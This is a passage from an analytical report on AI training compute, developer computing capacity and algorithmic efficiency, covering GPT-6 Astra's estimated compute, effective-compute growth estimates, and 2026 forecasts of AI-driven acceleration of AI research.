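Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because developers pay for the work months before release. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for pre-training, a utilisation of 15% to 35%. At $2 per hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H800 chips would cost $2.2 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations to estimate how this uncertainty affects the shares.

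MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers computing services bought from other companies but not its own hardware.

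These are shares of spending. The final run's share of operations is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments due to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If the final run accounts for 10% of spending at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, the final run performs about 18% of the operations.

The three companies differ greatly in size, so the finding that final runs take a minority of spending is fairly robust. The exact share varies, so there is no fixed multiplier for converting a final run's compute into development compute. The shares in the table imply multipliers from 4.4 to 10.4. Only MiniMax fits Denain and Wu's expectation that companies behind the frontier would need fewer experiments and so have higher shares. The share can also change from year to year. If OpenAI spent no more on final runs in 2025 than in 2024, final runs fell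 to about 5% of its spending.

### The projection for reasoning training

In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. If reasoning training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9% and the second by 82%, while the third multiplies it by 5.5. From then on, reasoning training can't grow much faster than total training compute, which no developer can increase 5.5-fold every four months. Epoch AI therefore expected the pace to last little more than a year.

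Later evidence suggests that the pace slowed. Even if OpenAI's o1 used only 10^22 FLOP for reasoning training, about as much as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and o3 used ten times as much, tenfold growth every four months from o3's release in April 2025 would have reached 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. That is nearly twice the estimate for all of Astra's training. At DeepSeek, reinforcement learning roughly doubled as a share of pre-training between January and December 2025, from 5.5% for the whole R1 project to over 10% for V3.2. Tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it more than 500 times.

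It is less clear that reasoning training slowed because it had caught up with pre-training. Grok 4 apparently reached that point in July 2025, but DeepSeek's reasoning training slowed far below it, so a shortage of suitable tasks or the difficulty of scaling the method may have mattered more for DeepSeek. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not report how much compute each received.

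### Did GPT-6 return to the trend?

Epoch AI also correctly predicted that GPT-6 would take much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as its largest-ever training run, so the comparison with GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on an outside estimate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so its training compute wasn't largely inherited from an older base model.

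Epoch AI's broader expectation, that training compute would return to its earlier growth rate, has less support. Compute grew from 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 to 9.4 × 10^26 for Astra in 18 months, or 2.8-fold a year. The range for GPT-4.5 puts the rate between 1.7-fold and 4.7-fold a year, so a return to the usual fourfold or fivefold growth is possible but unlikely. Astra is also far below the old pattern of 100-fold growth per GPT generation. It took about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly half of what that pattern implied for GPT-5. Two such steps from GPT-4 would have put GPT-6 at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 200 times the estimate for Astra.

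The known hardware details fit Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips were used, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each has about 2.5 times the 8-bit peak speed of an H100. Assuming the run lasted 90 days, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to 24% of the chips' 8-bit peak, close to the 23% that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training achieved. At 20% to 40% utilisation, a run of that length would total between 7.8 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

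That range straddles 10^27, the level You expected no new pre-training run to reach before 2027. Among models with an estimate, his forecast has held so far, though only narrowly. Reinforcement learning may account for part of Astra's total. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already exist. OpenAI said that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, so an estimate based on the chips that trained Astra could miss the compute used to run those models.

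A lack of chips no longer explains why the largest run isn't bigger. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Together, those runs would use about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 1.5 times as much as Astra. OpenAI's next run could be much larger, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. A run on all of them would use about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, given the same chips, duration and utilisation as Astra's.

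### Totals for whole developers

Because so many per-model figures are missing, Epoch AI has begun to estimate each developer's computing capacity. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives totals for five developers, covering research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly for users). It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak 8-bit speed of an H100 counts as two. Astra's 100,000 chips come to about 253,000 H100-equivalents. The last column shows the share of each developer's capacity that a run using that many H100-equivalents would occupy.

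| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share for a run on Astra's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 41% |

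All five could therefore have trained a model on Astra's scale in 2026. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's recent models may have used similar compute to Astra, but capacity alone isn't enough to determine how much of it Anthropic used for one run.

OpenAI has the best-documented series because it disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity grew about 4.1-fold a year, while power grew 3.1-fold, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Spending on cloud computing grew only 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion.

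The estimated growth rate also depends on the estimation method. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares the power-based estimates with estimates based on spending and rental prices. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method about 384,000. Capacity therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

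OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year, which imply another roughly fourfold rise in capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. On these figures, the resources available for AI development are growing faster than the compute used in the largest known training run.

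Developer-level totals avoid several problems with per-model figures. They include experiments, discarded runs and data generation, so nobody has to decide which model these belong to. A teacher model's compute is counted once, in its developer's total, rather than again for every student model. Shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning doesn't change the total. A developer that keeps its models' details secret still leaves evidence of its compute in power use, spending and construction.

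The main drawback is that the totals combine compute for R&D with compute for serving users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. If R&D's share fell from 70% to 50%, R&D capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025 while total capacity grew 4.5-fold. The two uses are also becoming harder to separate, because OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, and this inference contributes to research without training a model. Their use of these agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

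Which compute to count as a developer's is also unclear. Google and Meta use many of their chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers, so Epoch AI has to estimate what share goes to their AI labs. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes that compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but excludes it for OpenAI, which doesn't. This choice may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

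H100-equivalents measure peak speed, so they don't reflect differences in utilisation between developers. A developer's total also can't be compared with one model's benchmark scores, because the same chips support many models and future projects. Forecasters who want to predict a particular model's abilities still need an estimate of that model's compute, even if it is uncertain.

Developer-level totals are more useful for judging how long growth can last. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Their growth would then have to slow to the world's rate, unless chip production sped up.

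## Effective compute: adjusting the trend for better methods and data

Counts of chips and operations don't show how much more a model now learns from each operation than it did a few years ago. Effective compute is an attempt to include this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a reference date

The efficiency term is a compute multiplier that compounds over the years. In Epoch AI's usage, it covers both better algorithms and better data. If efficiency has doubled since the reference date, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP then, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Models from different years can then be compared on one scale, because each figure is the FLOP a developer would have needed with the methods and data of the reference date.

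If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Over three years it grows about 3,400-fold, the product of a 125-fold increase in compute and a 27-fold increase in efficiency.

The efficiency term is much less certain than the compute term. By outside estimates, GPT-6 Astra took about 47 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier. If efficiency improved threefold each year, its effective compute would be about 2,200 times GPT-4's. The ratio would be about 230 at 1.57-fold a year, the rate from the experiment with seven corpora and seven model designs, and about 150,000 at tenfold a year.

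### Fitting a rate to published models

Most estimates of efficiency growth come from published models. One approach is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. Few models reach any given level, so a single pair can dominate the result. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or 240 million-fold a year.

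The other approach fits one equation to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Their starting point was the Chinchilla study's formula for how loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and training tokens (D). They replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow over time:

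loss = E + A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which methods make parameters and data more productive. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls with model size and data. E is the loss that no model could avoid. The researchers set it to zero in their preferred version because their data were too noisy to estimate it. Since training compute is about 6ND, better methods increase effective compute at a yearly rate of n + d, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

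The median estimate of this halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grows 2.7-fold per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Over five years, that interval widens to between 18-fold and about 10,000-fold. The researchers also tried around 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

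Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold in their dataset. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better data, because both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

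### Whitfill's objection

In the equation, every developer has the same efficiency on any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the result, because developers differ in quality and choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

Suppose two developers release equally good models in the same year, one trained on 1 trillion tokens with better methods and the other on 4 trillion. A fit that ignores the difference in methods underestimates β, because four times as much data appears to have brought no benefit. Since datasets grew over the years as models improved, the fit then attributes some of the improvement that came from more data to the passage of time.

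The error could be large. β is around 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but around 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated exponential rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the fit overstates this rate about ninefold. Dividing the rate by nine would reduce threefold growth a year to 3^(1/9), or 1.13-fold, and the gain over five years from 243-fold to less than twofold.

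That is an extreme reading, and Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since developers with the largest datasets may have the best methods. The fit would then attribute some of the effect of methods to data and underestimate progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and publication dates. When the true rate was 45% a year, the fit estimated 93% if better methods went with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% if they went with larger ones (+0.5). These estimates depend heavily on how much the simulated developers differ.

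Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, later described the objection in Epoch AI's newsletter as potentially devastating. More data of the same kind would not resolve it, but experiments would, because in an experiment the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

### An advantage that grows with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures the gains by experiment. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, with up to 29 million parameters, and compared them with LSTMs, the older design. They also removed later improvements from the Transformer, one at a time and in combination. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, an overestimate like the one in the experiment with seven corpora.

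The factor of 7.9 applies only at one level of performance. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the Transformer's advantage was 29-fold. At the compute budgets of 2017, the researchers estimate that it was about 77-fold. An earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI cites, gave 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A curve through those two points is

advantage = 6.3 × (C / 10^15)^0.42,

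where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 2.6. The formula gives about 14,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, and the earlier version's own extrapolation gave more than 20,000-fold. Small errors in the exponent matter a lot over such a distance. Raising it from 0.42 to 0.47 would multiply the result at 10^23 FLOP by 2.5.

The current version is more modest. It extrapolates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and divides the total gain over the LSTM into three parts:

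- the switch to the Transformer: 352-fold
- the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data: 3.7-fold
- everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs: 2.6-fold

Their product is about 3,400-fold, against a published total of 3,360-fold. By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's advantage at 6.6-fold for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold for 10^25. In their equation, the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so its advantage can grow only slightly.

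If a newer method's advantage over an older one depends on compute, no single multiplier describes it. The growth rate of efficiency also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose design stays the same while their compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, because the LSTMs' disadvantage grows with scale. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary dense Transformers, so the growth rate in that comparison is zero. Over three years without any new methods, effective compute would grow about 300-fold with the LSTM as reference and 69-fold with the dense Transformer.

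Forecasters should therefore use a recent method as the reference, because a future developer who doesn't adopt a new method will use last year's Transformer, not an LSTM. The finding also means that small developers gained much less from better algorithms than large ones did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware under Moore's law.

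The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive, but the large figures are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. The researchers found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Their total is also further from Ho and colleagues' than the remaining 6.5-fold difference they report (3,360 versus 22,000) suggests, because the smaller figure covers eleven years and the larger one covers nine.

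### Why the yearly rates differ

The estimates in the table run from 1.57-fold to tenfold a year. All but the last exclude post-training.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Growth over three years | Training compute | Yardstick | Better data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with seven corpora and seven designs | 1.57× | 3.9× | 10^19 FLOP | Easy question sets | Included |
| Gundlach and colleagues, current version | 2.1× | 9× | Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Loss | Excluded |
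| The same study, earlier version | 2.23× | 11× | Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | Loss | Literature estimate |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7×, often rounded to 3× | 20× | Published models up to 2023 | Loss | Included but not separated |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1,000× (8× to 125,000×) | Recent models | General capability | Included |

Scale probably explains part of the spread. An experiment at a fixed 10^19 FLOP cannot detect gains that appear only in larger runs. A fit to published models includes those gains but attributes them to the passage of time, because later models also used more compute.

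Estimates also depend on the measure used, since benchmark scores can overstate general progress and loss can miss it. Ho thinks the risk of inflated scores should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since models do generalise to some extent. Estimates in Epoch AI's collection that mostly use newer models and include some post-training range from threefold to about twentyfold a year.

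Differences in how the estimates treat data help explain the top of the range but can't explain the whole ranking, since the lowest estimate includes better data and the next two are higher without measuring it. Ho notes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and that their designs don't differ enough to account for this. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including synthetic data, though it isn't clear that the figures support this.

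Post-training may account for most of the remaining difference. Early reasoning training gave a one-time gain of about tenfold, which is equivalent to 3.2-fold a year over two years. Multiplying this by threefold annual progress in pre-training gives 9.5-fold a year, close to Ho's guess. Over five years, the same gain is equivalent to only 1.6-fold a year, so a rate that includes it depends on the period chosen and may not continue.

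None of these estimates is good enough to use alone. A forecaster who needs a rate for pre-training at a fixed scale could reasonably use a factor of 1.5 to 3 per year. For all software progress at the frontier, Ho's range of 2 to 50 per year reflects the uncertainty, but compounded over three years its ends differ by a factor of more than 15,000.

### When missing compute looks like efficiency

The estimated efficiency gain is the improvement that recorded compute doesn't account for, so leaving compute out of the record inflates the estimate. Suppose one developer needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it pre-training, to reach a certain score last year. This year, another developer reaches the same score with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Measured by total compute, efficiency improved threefold, but a database that records only pre-training would show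 a sixfold gain.

Leaving out a teacher model has the same effect. DistilBERT's compute saving, for example, disappears once the count includes the training of its teacher, BERT. Developers who already have the teacher still save compute, but distillation doesn't help them go beyond the best existing model. Epoch AI therefore warns that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models: if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce its capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't make a new 10^25 FLOP run more capable.

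Omissions can cancel out of effective compute if the same counting rule applies to both compute and efficiency. Suppose that compute truly grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, but the record omits some reinforcement learning and shows compute growing only fourfold. Efficiency estimated from that record would then appear to grow 3.75-fold a year. Effective compute would still grow 15-fold, but a forecaster would overestimate how much progress would continue without extra chips.

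The errors do not cancel when the two terms come from different sources. A forecaster who multiplied the complete fivefold figure for compute by the inflated 3.75-fold figure for efficiency would get 18.75-fold growth a year. After three years, the projection would be about twice as high as it should be.

### From efficiency rates to forecasts

The assumed rate of efficiency growth can change a forecast by years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, effective compute rises about 480-fold in three years with efficiency growth of 1.57-fold a year, and 125,000-fold with tenfold growth. An ability that requires 10,000 times today's effective compute would then arrive after about four and a half years at the slow rate and two years and four months at the fast one. If training compute stopped growing, the same ability would take about 20 years at the slow rate and four at the fast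 one. These last two figures assume that efficiency would keep improving without larger training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

Well-known forecasting models have used effective compute in this way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three of them. The first, Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report, converted expected algorithmic progress into the equivalent growth in training compute and gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI cites an argument that this was more than a decade too late because the report underestimated software progress. The other two models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, add a feedback loop:

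1. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in AI research.
2. The automated work and the compute for experiments increase the total research effort.
3. More research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find.
4. The model multiplies efficiency by training compute to get the new effective compute, and the loop repeats.

The strength of the loop depends on the returns to research, usually called r. Doubling all research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress can accelerate without more compute when r is above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, which makes acceleration slightly more likely than not.

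Estimates of r start from the historical rate of efficiency growth, which many assume is threefold a year. Epoch AI suggests that correcting this to tenfold would raise r several-fold. By the definition above, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly rate, so it would rise 2.1-fold (ln 10 / ln 3), which is still enough to move an estimate of 0.5 past the threshold. But if much of the past improvement came from larger training runs, these estimates attribute too much of it to researchers' work, and r is too high.

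The historical growth rate of effective compute is also used to convert efficiency gains into years of AI progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that automated research could raise efficiency by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. It treats this as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the recent rate was 50-fold a year, the same improvement would equal only 3.5 to 9.4 years.

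### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also builds its model around effective compute. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute a developer needs for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe three ways to set this requirement, based on the length of coding tasks that models can complete, AI companies' revenue, or coding uplift. They prefer coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. In August, their median dates for the automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

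Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts in November after new evidence on the pace of progress from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

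They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect such an AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this change because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

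Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if overall progress doubles in speed while compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that efficiency would then have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work would speed up by the square of that number.

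Cotra's estimate depends on how fast efficiency grew in the past. If efficiency accounted for a share s of past logarithmic growth in effective compute, efficiency must now grow 1 + 1/s times as fast as it did then. The table shows the result for fivefold growth in compute.

| Past efficiency growth per year | Share of past growth (s) | Speed-up in efficiency growth | Speed-up in researchers' work |
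|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 22% | 5.6× | 31× |
| 3× | 41% | 3.5× | 12× |
| 10× | 59% | 2.7× | 7× |

The lower the past rate, the more AI must have sped up research to produce the same doubling. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, which happens to match the middle row. Cotra's estimate, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, is about tenfold but very uncertain.

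Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the new evidence as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. If many improvements appear only in larger training runs, progress could slow when training compute stops growing. Davidson adds that METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks counts against such a slowdown.

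Anthropic's safety policy now uses a related measure. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

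The policy's second condition requires Anthropic to separate growth in compute from growth in efficiency. If its count of compute left out a rising amount of reinforcement learning or data generation, some of the progress that came from extra compute would look like the work of automated researchers. Anthropic has the records to avoid this mistake, but outsiders who rely on public estimates of training compute do not.
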